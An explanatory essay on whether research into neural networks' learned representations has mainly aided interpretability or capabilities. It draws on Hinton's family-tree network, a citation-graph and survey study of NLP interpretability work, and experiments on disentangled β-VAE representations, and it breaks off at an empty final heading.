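# Has research on learned representations mainly served interpretability or capabilities? The historical record

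## What research on learned representations is, and how its effects can be traced

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units, also called neurons, with weighted connections between them. Engineers train the network rather than writing its rules by hand. They give it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Layers of hidden units sit between the input and the output, and nobody specifies in advance what those units should stand for. Each input produces a pattern of activity in the hidden units, and this pattern is the network's learned representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that a unit responds to, such as an edge in a photograph or the past tense in a sentence.

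Since the 1980s researchers have inspected these patterns, visualized them and tried to train networks that produce tidier ones. Some wanted to understand what a network was doing, and others wanted to make it more capable. It matters which aim the work has mainly served, because several plans for making AI safe depend on finding the concepts inside a model, and a finding that helps people inspect a system may also help them build a stronger one.

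### A small network that learned two families

Geoffrey Hinton, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a small early example in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, yield 104 facts about these people. The network had to complete a fact from its first two terms. For example, given "Colin" and "has-aunt", it should name Colin's aunts.

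The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, and only one unit in each group is on at a time. This coding doesn't show which people are similar, since any two people look equally different. The person units feed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Activity then passes through a layer of twelve units and a layer of six to the output, which has one unit per person. Because the person units feed only six hidden units, the network can't use a separate hidden unit for each of the 24 people and has to represent different people with some of the same units.

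Each unit multiplies the activity of each unit below it by a weight, adds up the results, xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢyᵢ, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1, yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)). The network was trained with back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented in *Nature*. Back-propagation works backwards from the error at the output, computing whether a slight increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Hinton ran 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts and held back four.

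He then looked at the weights leading into the six person units. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties were given in the input. No unit encoded the first person's sex, because it didn't help predict the answer. The relationship already determines the answer's sex (an aunt is a woman).

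Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting weights. It got all four held-back facts right the first time and three of the four the second. Four test cases are very few, but the people in those questions had never appeared with the right answers during training. Simple association would have favored wrong answers, so the network must have used its hidden features to get them right.

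Researchers call such a code distributed because several units together represent each person and each unit helps represent many people. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls the alternative, one unit per entity, a local representation. Hinton's code is also at least partly a disentangled representation, because separate units represent nationality, generation and family branch. In larger networks, a feature need not correspond to any single unit. If we treat the activities of six units as the coordinates of a point in six-dimensional space, a feature can correspond to a direction in that space, which is a weighted mixture of units.

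### Transformers, attention and perplexity

Hinton's network predicted a third symbol from two, whereas a modern language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. Most such models are transformers, which are distinguished by attention, an operation in which each token draws information from other tokens. For each token, the model scores the tokens it may draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In "The pianist stopped because her hands were cold", the token "her" might take most of its information from "pianist". A transformer runs many of these operations side by side, each called an attention head.

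Capabilities research and interpretability research influence each other, and attention is an example of a method developed for performance that later became a tool for interpretability. In *Mechanistic?*, their history of language-model interpretability, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount that researchers developed attention for machine translation and first built transformers for translation and for parsing sentences. People started to read attention weights as clues to how a model works only afterwards.

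Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. It equals exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in a hundred would have a perplexity of 100. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review whose journal version appeared in 2013, describes early work that lowered perplexity from 140 to 102 by adding recurrence, which lets a network carry information forward from word to word. In a speech recogniser, the same change cut the share of wrong words from 17.2% to 14.4%. Both results are capability gains because they improve what a model can do. Reducing the resources a model needs for a task would also count.

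### What the founders wanted

Hinton's 1986 paper belongs to psychology as much as to computing. He presented it at the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society, and it opens with two theories of meaning. One defines a concept by its features, the other by its relations to other concepts. The family network connected the two by learning features from relations alone. In a conference keynote decades later, Hinton said he had introduced the model as "a theory of how people learn what words mean", not as language technology (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*).

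The interests of the researchers around him support this. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, begins with the question "What makes people smarter than machines?" Yoshua Bengio, who started reading this literature around 1985, recalled in Armilla AI's *People & AI* that many in the movement were cognitive scientists and neuroscientists looking for general principles of intelligence.

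The work also had aims outside psychology. Hinton wrote in 1986 that back-propagation was highly implausible as an account of learning in real brains, so the paper can at most be a theory of what people learn, not how they learn it. The abstract of his later survey, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, describes a major goal of the field as discovering efficient procedures by which networks construct internal representations, a goal engineers could share. Hinton told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that getting new representations without putting them in by hand was one of the big problems in AI. He also remembered that once the method worked, he and his colleagues thought they could solve everything with enough data.

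In the same conversation, Hinton said the family data had 112 examples with eight held back, but the numbers in his 1986 paper are 104 and four. The error is harmless, but it is a reason to prefer what people wrote at the time over what they recalled later, if the two disagree.

In their review, Bengio and colleagues define representation learning as learning representations "that make it easier to extract useful information when building classifiers or other predictors". At the time, engineers spent much of their effort designing input features by hand, and the review presents learned features as the way to avoid this. To make representations useful for prediction, they argue for disentangling, which means separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as possible. A network could instead be trained to ignore whatever does not matter for one task, such as the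 lighting in a photograph, but a representation often has to serve several tasks, and nobody knows beforehand what each will need. Bengio's essay *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) goes further and claims that whoever could identify and separate the underlying factors "would have almost solved the learning problem".

Bengio's later statements sound more like Hinton's. In *Yoshua Bengio*, from The Mind of the Universe, he said, "My main quest is to understand the principles that underlie intelligence". In *Five questions answered by Yoshua Bengio*, written for a 2017 neuroscience conference, he held that the principles explaining the brain would also let people build intelligent machines. On this view, understanding intelligence and building it are nearly the same project, but the goal is to understand intelligence in general, not what a particular trained network computes.

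### Three purposes, often in one paper

Research on learned representations has therefore served at least three purposes. It can help people understand a model (interpretability), improve a model (capabilities), or develop a theory of the mind. Hinton's paper mostly serves the third purpose, which a choice between interpretability and capabilities leaves out.

One paper can serve all three purposes because they can draw on the same fact. If a single unit represents nationality, a person can read it directly, a second network can learn from it with few examples, and a psychologist can compare it with the categories people use. The purposes also support one another. In the *Geoffrey Hinton interview* on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, Hinton recalled lobbying Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist he expected to referee the *Nature* paper. Hinton said Sutherland was impressed that one could look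 at the learned codes and understand the individual features. Readable features thus helped get the training method taken seriously, and it was later used to train far larger networks.

Later papers list these purposes together in a single sentence. Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, lists interpretability, efficient learning, fairness and human-like generalisation as the expected benefits of representations that capture structure in the data. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the promised benefits of disentangled representations are interpretability, robustness and simpler prediction. The paper cites the review by Bengio and colleagues for all three, although the review argues for disentangling mainly on the grounds of robustness and prediction. A reader who relied on that citation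 alone would overestimate how much of the review's argument concerns interpretability.

A researcher's purpose at the time of writing is also a poor guide to how the work will be used. Hinton told Mitchell that in 2012, when neural networks were outperforming other methods on speech and images, the large companies did not realise they would work for language, and "nor really did we". Yet Hinton's own first striking example had been a tiny language model.

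The family network also provides a smaller example of the same point. After every update, Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2%, so that only weights that reduced the error stayed large. He said he used this "weight decay" to make the weights easier to interpret. Engineers now routinely use it to help networks perform well on new data. But statisticians had been penalising large coefficients for their own reasons since well before 1986, so engineers may not owe the technique to work on interpretability.

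A capability externality is a capability gain that follows from research done for another purpose. The term comes from AI safety, where the worry is that a method may score better on a safety test only because it makes the model better at everything. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and general capabilities* advises safety researchers to attend to such side effects and try to speed up safety relative to general capabilities. By this definition, better classifiers that came out of the programme in Bengio's review are not externalities, since better prediction was the aim, but better language models that came out of Hinton's theory of meaning would be.

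### How much a later advance owes an earlier finding

To call a gain an externality of the research, one has to show that the research led to it. A gain can depend on research to four different degrees, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a team studying a code-writing model discovers a neuron whose activity rises with every opening bracket and falls with every closing one. A year later, a second group releases a model that handles deeply nested code much better.

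The connection may be only a *background citation*. The second group mentions the bracket neuron in its introduction, among a dozen studies of what models learn. Removing that sentence would not change the new model.

The finding may be a *named inspiration*. The group writes that it got the idea of adding a dedicated counter to the network from the bracket neuron. The group then worked out the counter by trial and error. Programmers have counted brackets for decades, so the idea could easily have come from somewhere else.

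When a finding *determined a design choice*, its effect is visible in the product, which would have been different without it. For example, the first team might also have reported that the neuron stops responding beyond eight levels of nesting, and the second group might therefore have built a counter that goes to sixty-four and put it in the layer where the neuron sits.

Finally, the finding may have been *necessary*, meaning that without it the advance would have come much later or not at all. This would be the case if the improvement worked by reading that same neuron and correcting it when it stopped responding, no other method worked, and nobody was close to finding one.

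The evidence gets harder to find with each grade. A reference list is enough to establish the first, and the authors' own words can support the second. The third requires a passage or a record that ties a specific choice to the finding. The fourth requires knowing what would have happened without the finding. If performance falls when the counter is removed, that shows the model needs the counter, but someone might still have thought of it without the bracket neuron. Independent invention is also common. Hinton told Mitchell that several different groups had invented back-propagation.

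Hinton's paper can be used to test the scale. In their review, Bengio and colleagues credit him with introducing distributed representations for symbols, and credit work by Bengio and others in 2003 with first developing them for statistical language modelling, by learning a list of numbers for each word. The recurrent network that lowered perplexity to 102 improved on that line of models. This citation trail, a chain of papers with some account of what each took from the last, leads from a theory of meaning to a capability gain. Bengio recalls reading Hinton's early papers and taking him as a role model, which is evidence of inspiration. The learned word codes suggest a design choice as well, but nothing in the trail shows that Hinton's paper was necessary for the gain.

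A citation alone is much weaker evidence than this. Researchers also cite to place their work in a field, to satisfy referees, or to support a claim that the cited paper hardly makes, as with the three promises of disentanglement. A missing citation doesn't prove independence either. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that recent interpretability research often reinvents older methods and findings, and that popular guides for newcomers begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Ideas also spread through talks, code and job changes. So even a complete map of who cites whom in language research would show only which work was acknowledged, and someone would have to read the papers to tell whether one depended on another.

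## What a citation graph and a survey show about language research

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) wrote *From Insights to Actions* in response to a common complaint that studies of how language models work rarely help anyone build better ones. They linked 185,384 papers by their citations, surveyed 138 people in language research and sorted several hundred papers by hand.

Mosbach's team looked at more than research on learned representations. They counted as interpretability and analysis research, or IA, every paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. A study of the neurons that respond to the past tense and a set of test sentences for measuring stereotypes would both qualify. For *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2025) had a language model label 2,009 papers on interpreting language systems. Within natural language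 processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems, two thirds of the papers explain how a system's output depends on its input, without looking at what happens in between. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read some property off a network's internal activity, accounts for about 12%. Mechanistic interpretability, which works out what individual neurons and attention heads do, also accounts for about 12%. Calderon and Reichart chose their papers differently from Mosbach's team, so the shares may not match. Still, an average over all IA research probably reflects work on inputs and outputs more than work on representations.

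### How the team built the graph

The graph starts from 9,248 papers from the 2018 to 2023 ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences in NLP. The team used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to add everything these papers cite and everything that cites them. The resulting graph has 786,376 citations.

Authors submit each paper to a track, such as machine translation or summarization, and both conferences have had an IA track since 2020. The starting set contains 477 IA papers. The yearly number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than in any other track that existed throughout that period. Some of this growth may come from how the team classified papers, because it counted EMNLP 2023's track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as IA, a title that also covers papers that build models.

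Papers from other venues have no track, so the team trained a classifier to assign each one to one of eleven tracks or "other" from its title and abstract. Its F1 score was 0.61. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of papers assigned to a track that belong there, and recall, the share of papers belonging to a track that are assigned to it. The score is low, but the tracks overlap. A paper on gender bias in translation could fit the translation track or the ethics track, and the classifier is marked wrong if its choice differs from the paper's label.

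Whether the classifier can recognize IA papers matters more. The team tested it on 556 papers that two of them had annotated by hand, 50 of which were IA, and it classified 488 correctly. They report a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.42, and conclude that their estimates are conservative because the classifier misses IA papers. These numbers can't all be correct. With perfect precision, each of the 68 errors would be a missed IA paper, but the sample contained only 50 IA papers. The numbers are consistent if the precision and recall values were swapped. In that case, the classifier would have found all 50 IA papers and wrongly labeled 68 others as IA (50/118 = 0.42), so it would overcount IA papers.

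The team also checked the main results without the classifier, using only citations between ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks are known. IA papers received 2,283 such citations, and 37.1% came from other IA papers, so most came from work in other tracks. That is normal for a track at these conferences, though, and IA falls about in the middle on this measure. IA work made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models, but 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

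### Two measures of standing

A few famous papers collect a large share of all citations, so averages mislead. The team instead used the Citation Success Index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, devised it to compare journals. Their formula is

S = Σ_c [P_t(>c) + ½P_t(c)] P_r(c)

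Here P_t(>c) is the share of papers in the first group with more than c citations, P_t(c) is the share with exactly c, and P_r(c) is the same share in the second group. Ties count as half a win. Suppose three IA papers have 2, 5 and 9 citations and three translation papers have 1, 5 and 7. The IA paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairings and ties in one, so the index is 5.5/9, or 61%. If the most cited IA paper had 9,000 citations instead of 9, the index would stay the same.

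For IA and machine translation papers from 2023, the index was 57.1%. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than IA that year. IA's lead over translation was modest. By comparison, Milojević and colleagues found an index of 56% for *Nature* against *Science*, and about 70% for a journal against one with half its impact factor, which is roughly a journal's average citations per recent paper.

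More citations don't always mean more use. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey in which thousands of authors rated the influence of works they had cited. In 53.6% of cases, the work had at most a minor influence on their research choices. The chance of a major influence rose with a work's citation count, but was still only 15.6% at 1,000 citations.

The other measure is betweenness centrality, which reflects how many of the shortest citation chains between pairs of papers run through a given paper. For a paper v, B(v) = Σ σ_st(v)/σ_st, summed over all pairs of papers s and t, where σ_st is the number of shortest chains between s and t, and σ_st(v) is the number that pass through v. A probing paper that both parsing and translation researchers cite would score high if those two groups had few other links. IA had the second-highest median betweenness of all tracks, 1.23 × 10⁻⁷,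 after large language models with 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

Mosbach's team treats a high betweenness score as a sign that a paper matters to the field as a whole. But Leydesdorff (2009), in *"Betweenness Centrality" as an Indicator of the "Interdisciplinarity" of Scientific Journals*, found that betweenness indicates interdisciplinarity only within a local group of journals and after a correction for size. Otherwise it largely reflects how many links a journal has. In the NLP graph, the correlation between betweenness and citation counts is 0.328, so betweenness adds some information beyond the counts. But a paper that two communities mention in their introductions is a bridge in the graph even if neither uses it.

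### New methods, but seldom the famous ones

To better gauge how researchers use the papers they cite, Mosbach and colleagues relied on two labels that Semantic Scholar automatically attaches to citations, one of which gives the citation's purpose. Researchers cite the best-known IA papers mostly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. They cite well-known papers from other tracks most often for their methods.

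Semantic Scholar's other label marks some citations as "highly influential". The team collected 456 non-IA papers with such a citation to at least one of the ten most-cited IA papers, and noted the themes of each. Over 33% of them, or about 150 papers, propose a new method. The team presents these as counterexamples to the claim that IA work doesn't lead to better models.

Their two examples are quite different, however. Several new methods for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, cite an analysis of those examples, and the finding may well have determined a design choice. Several new methods for reducing bias cite datasets of stereotypes. Researchers who test a method on such a dataset depend on it, but they may not have learned anything from it about what a model represents.

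The automatic label does not separate the two cases. It goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), in which an expert sorted 465 citations between NLP papers into four classes: related work, comparison, using the cited work and extending it. The last two classes count as important, so a citation can qualify just because the citing paper used the cited paper's software or test set. Of the 465 citations, 14.6% qualified. The share was 10.3% in another dataset, described in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of such studies.

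Valenzuela and colleagues then trained a classifier on signals such as how often a paper cites a work and in which section. When they set it to catch 90% of the important citations, 65% of the citations it flagged were important. If Semantic Scholar's labels are about that accurate, about 160 of the 456 papers are wrongly flagged. *Incidental or influential?* (2017) retested the signals on the same 465 citations and confirmed that repeated citation is a good sign of influence. It found a different result for the similarity of the two papers' abstracts, and with only 69 important citations in the data, it is hard to say which result is right.

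The 33% figure also lacks a baseline. Of the 50 most-cited non-IA papers in the graph, 32% propose a new method, so papers influenced by IA seem about as likely to do so as highly cited papers in general. And the team worked from titles and abstracts, which rarely explain where an idea came from.

The result for those 50 famous papers points the other way. Semantic Scholar marks 22 of them as highly influenced by at least one IA paper and 28 as not highly influenced by any. Mosbach's team concludes that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them. The 28 negative labels are more reliable than the 22 positive ones, because the classifier catches nine in ten important citations but also flags many unimportant ones.

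Even so, the comparison is somewhat unfair to IA. The famous papers include HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset from 2018, two years before the conferences had an IA track. A dataset of questions is unlikely to depend on studies of model internals anyway. A more informative comparison would include only new models and training methods that came out after the findings they might have used.

The two results are compatible. IA work seems to have contributed to many specialized methods, especially for reasoning, factual knowledge and bias. Fewer of the papers it influenced concern pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a language model) or changes of architecture. Improvements in those two areas can carry over to everything a model does, so they matter more for capabilities than a technique that mostly reduces stereotypes.

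### What people in the field believe

Respondents to the survey, which ran from March to June 2024, rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements: that the previous five years of progress in NLP would have been impossible without findings from interpretability and analysis research, and that it would have been slower. Most thought it would have been slower but not impossible, which is a fairly clear judgement that the work was not necessary. However, respondents were guessing about what would have happened, and the team deliberately left "progress" undefined.

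Views also depended on the kind of work. For research on bias and other social effects, 72% of respondents called IA very important, and 63% did for reasoning and factuality. For engineering large language models, 31% called it unimportant and 47% somewhat important, leaving about a fifth who called it very important. Asked why IA matters, 90% of respondents chose understanding what models can and can't do, and half chose improving what models can do.

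The survey also found influence that a citation graph can miss, since someone who drops a bad idea after reading an analysis paper may never cite the paper. Of the respondents who don't work on IA, 60% said it gives them research ideas, and 65% said it changes their view of what models can do. Only nine of the 138 said it doesn't affect their work at all.

People who work on IA, read a lot of it or often use its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better. Or they may have the average IA paper in mind, while the others think of the few famous ones. If the second explanation is right, both groups could be correct, since a field can have a few very useful papers and many that nobody acts on.

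Respondents were self-selected. The team advertised the survey on mailing lists, on social media and through its own contacts, and 39% of respondents work on IA. People who consider the subject useless are unlikely to spend twelve minutes on a questionnaire about it, so it means little that 133 of 138 called it important. PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, which also included five full professors and one practitioner who doesn't do research. The 27 industry researchers may include some who train large models, but the question about engineering such models needs answers from many more of them.

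Respondents could also name IA papers that had influenced their work, and 29 papers came up more than once. Of these, 34% analyze representations, 24% use probing and 21% study attention. Among the 50 most-cited IA papers, only 16% involve probing, while a third are about evaluation. The numbers are small, but research on learned representations seems to make up a larger share of the papers respondents named as influences than of the most-cited papers.

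A quarter of those who replied to a question about what IA research lacks said it lacks a unified picture. Practical usefulness and improvements to models were among the next most common answers. Several people rejected the premise that the work has to improve anything, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

### What the graph leaves out

Every citation in the graph is to or from an ACL or EMNLP paper. If a paper at a machine-learning conference took an idea from a laboratory's blog post, the graph doesn't include that link. This is a serious gap for a study of capabilities, because many new architectures and training methods appear at machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the biggest machine-learning conferences, accepted 19,662 main-track papers between 2020 and 2023, while ACL and EMNLP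 accepted 6,726.

Blog posts are another gap. Mosbach's team acknowledges that much mechanistic interpretability work appears on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's own site. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a keyword search of an academic database found only 23 publications on "mechanistic interpretability" for 2024. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a collection of about 13,000 papers and posts on the subject, some from blogs that academic databases don't index. Much of the difference must come from broader criteria, since the larger collection covers more years and isn't limited to one phrase. That collection is meant to help researchers find related mechanisms, so it doesn't record which later models used them.

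Other recent studies of the literature count topics but don't trace influence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps peer-reviewed safety research by the terms that occur together in titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety research rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5% of the safety papers, though the number of interpretability papers grew roughly twentyfold. These figures describe how much work people publish under each heading, but they don't show whether or how much that work influenced capabilities.

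The closest follow-up to the 2024 paper is *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by twelve researchers, including Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva from the 2024 team. They propose judging interpretability work by whether it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They read the 2024 result as showing that the work's influence is mainly conceptual, because most papers that cite it don't credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This reading is more cautious than the 2024 paper's conclusion that IA has had "a great impact on NLP". But it goes slightly beyond the data, since the 2024 team never read individual citations to see what the citing papers credited.

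Orgad and colleagues add evidence from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions drew a complaint from at least one reviewer that the work wasn't actionable enough. They partly blame incentives. A new training method has to beat existing ones on a benchmark before other researchers take it seriously, but an interpretability paper can get published because its method is new. They also collect cases in which findings led to better methods, such as techniques for editing a model's stored facts, but concede that these are a relatively small part of the literature.

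Language models could now do much of the reading that the 2024 team had to skip. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), experts picked the four references that each paper builds on most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same. On average, only 1.72 of the model's four choices matched the expert's, though the experts often accepted its other choices as reasonable when they saw them. *MasterSet* (2026) reports a similar result for identifying which earlier works a paper must cite, with the model's judgments differing from the experts' no more than the experts' differed from each other. Rerunning the 2024 analysis with such a model could replace the crude "highly influential" label, but the results would still be uncertain because experts disagree about which references a paper depends on.

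## Experiments on whether disentangled representations improve models

To test whether disentangled representations make models better, researchers trained many networks whose representations were disentangled to different degrees, gave them all the same task and compared the results. Citation counts and survey answers can't establish whether a property of representations has this effect.

### How a β-VAE separates factors

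Most of these networks are variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, called the latent units, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from that list. For each unit, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they describe, so the value it receives is slightly noisy.

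Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one number, β, to the VAE's training objective. The network adjusts its weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

L = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − β D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction as the log of the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the encoder's random draws. The second term penalizes information in the encoder's output. q(z|x) is that output for the image, and p(z) is a fixed reference in which every unit follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's output departs from that reference. For a single unit with mean μ and spread σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty but gives the decoder no information. A unit with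 μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when β = 1, as in the ordinary VAE. When β = 4, the penalty is about 15 nats, so encoding that value improves the overall objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than that.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offered an explanation of why a higher penalty on information makes the network sort the factors into separate units, as well as send less information. They used pictures of white shapes that vary in position, size, shape and rotation, and gradually allowed a simplified model to pass on more information about these factors. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position, because drawing a shape a few pixels off ruins the reconstruction. It added size at around 6 nats, then shape, and finally rotation. The best level of precision therefore differs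 between factors. The encoder adds independent noise to each unit, so it can only vary precision unit by unit, and giving each factor its own unit uses the least information.

Burgess and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but a second experiment fits it. They used images of a blurry spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four units, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

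Dittadi describes the representations that a higher β produces as more structured but less informative, and in pictures the lost detail appears as blur. No single value of β suits every dataset. Higgins and colleagues used β = 250 for photographs of celebrities and β = 5 for chairs.

Like earlier advocates of disentangling, they hoped for units that a person could interpret and for faster learning of new tasks. They also expected a network to handle combinations absent from its training data, so that one trained on small green apples and big red ones would recognize a big green one. Faster learning and handling new combinations are both capability gains. The first sentence of the paper's abstract links them to interpretability by calling interpretable, factorized representations an important precursor of AI that learns and reasons as people do.

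To measure disentanglement, Higgins and colleagues took pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, and differ in the others. They averaged the differences between the paired images' codes and trained a linear classifier to predict from the average which factor the pairs shared. If size has its own unit, that unit hardly changes within a pair, so the classifier can easily identify size as the shared factor. Later groups devised other scores and penalties. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, for example, directly penalize statistical dependence between units. Nearly all the scores require knowing the true factors of every image, so most of this research uses artificial pictures of simple objects.

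### Twelve thousand models and no reliable gain

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues tested on a large scale whether disentangled representations let models learn from less data. They first proved that no method can learn such representations from unlabeled data alone without assumptions about both the model and the data.

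A small example shows why. Suppose a program draws discs whose size s and brightness b are independent and follow standard bell curves. Define u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. These mixtures are also independent and follow standard bell curves, and they determine s and b. A program that started from u and v could therefore draw the same discs equally often, so the discs alone give a learner no evidence for preferring one pair to the other. If it learns u and v, a change in size alone changes both of its units. By the theorem, such a scrambled alternative exists for any set of two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow bell curves.

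Locatello and colleagues remark that their result may not surprise specialists, since a similar one about separating mixed signals dates from 1999. They leave open the possibility that disentangling can work in practice. Real data have structure that a method can exploit if its assumptions happen to match. Burgess's account of the β-VAE describes one such assumption, that some factors matter more than others for the reconstruction.

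The experiments trained 12,600 models using six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points, on seven data sets. Reproducing the study would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random starting point accounted for the rest, so a model with a bad setting could score higher than one with a good setting if its starting point was luckier.

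A user would need labels to identify the lucky runs, which defeats the purpose of learning without labels. The team also took the settings that scored best on one data set and reused them on another, evaluating the results with a different score. This beat or matched a random choice in 54.9% of trials.

To measure data efficiency, the team trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, then divided the average accuracy after 100 labeled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. For example, a representation that gives 60% accuracy with 100 examples and 80% with 10,000 would score 0.75. One that gives 54% and 90% would score 0.60, despite being more accurate with 10,000 examples. Even a poor representation can get a perfect score of 1.0 if its accuracy stays at 30% regardless of the number of examples.

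More disentangled representations did not reliably give higher accuracy, though they tended to on the white-shape images and their variants, and to some degree on one other data set. Locatello and colleagues couldn't tell whether disentanglement caused this or whether the disentanglement scores partly measure how much information a representation contains.

Locatello and colleagues also urge caution about the negative result. Their models rarely disentangled the factors reliably, so well-disentangled representations might still help, for instance if researchers used labels to produce them. The study didn't test interpretability or fairness. They judge earlier successes more harshly. Researchers had already used β-VAEs in several applications, including one in which a robot policy learned in simulation transferred to the real world. Locatello and colleagues accept that these systems worked,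 but doubt that anyone had shown disentanglement was the cause.

### A harder task gives a different answer

Two of the same researchers, Francesco Locatello and Olivier Bachem, soon helped produce a positive result. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) used puzzles like those in an IQ test instead of factor recovery. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Within every row, one to three properties stay constant. All the objects in the top row might be red, and all those in the second row blue. The network has to pick the missing picture from six candidates, and the wrong ones share some of the right answer's properties.

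The team trained 360 autoencoders on the individual pictures, with different methods, settings and starting points, and then trained ten reasoning networks on each resulting representation, or 3,600 in all. Until about 20,000 training steps, networks that worked from more disentangled representations were clearly more accurate. By 100,000 steps the relationship was no longer strong, and accuracy depended more on how faithfully the autoencoder could reconstruct the pictures. Presumably the networks had by then learned to do the untangling themselves.

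The paper describes the early phase as learning from few samples, but each step used 32 freshly generated puzzles, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles. That is few only compared with the 3.2 million in a full run, and it is very different from learning a new task from a handful of examples.

The evidence is also correlational. Nobody varied a representation's disentanglement while holding everything else fixed, so the well-disentangled ones may have had some other advantage. The team did check one rival explanation, reconstruction quality, and found it a much weaker predictor in the early phase. The strength of the correlation also depended on which disentanglement score was used. Two of the five correlated strongly with early accuracy and two others only weakly, so a study that used only the weak pair might have reported little benefit.

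Van Steenkiste and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Locatello's study to the difficulty of the task. Locatello's classifiers had to read single factors from a list of ten numbers, which isn't hard even if the factors are mixed. Van Steenkiste's puzzles require comparing several factors across nine pictures. A network given an entangled code has to learn to separate the factors as well as compare them, whereas a disentangled code has already separated them.

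The studies' different measures may also have contributed to their different results. Suppose one representation gives accuracies of 40% and 80% with small and large amounts of data, and another gives 48% and 96%. The second is more accurate at both sizes, but Locatello's ratio of small-data to large-data accuracy is 0.5 for each. Van Steenkiste's team compared accuracy at each stage of training, which would have shown the difference.

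Tests from 2026 lean towards a benefit, but none is conclusive. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses nearly the same ratio, dividing classifiers' accuracy with 100 labels by their accuracy with 10,000. On one set of artificial images, its method scored 89.0%, against 86.3% for the runner-up. Both methods were designed for disentangling, so the comparison can't show that disentangling beats leaving the factors mixed.

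*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a larger effect in networks that predict the properties of molecules. A simple linear readout was trained to recover geometric information from each network's representations. The readout explained 29.6% of the variation after training on 50 labeled examples from PaiNN, compared with 26.2% after training on 2,000 from the older SchNet. The paper attributes this to the way PaiNN's representation is organized. But the two networks also have different architectures, and PaiNN's representation may simply contain more geometric information.

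### New combinations, and robots

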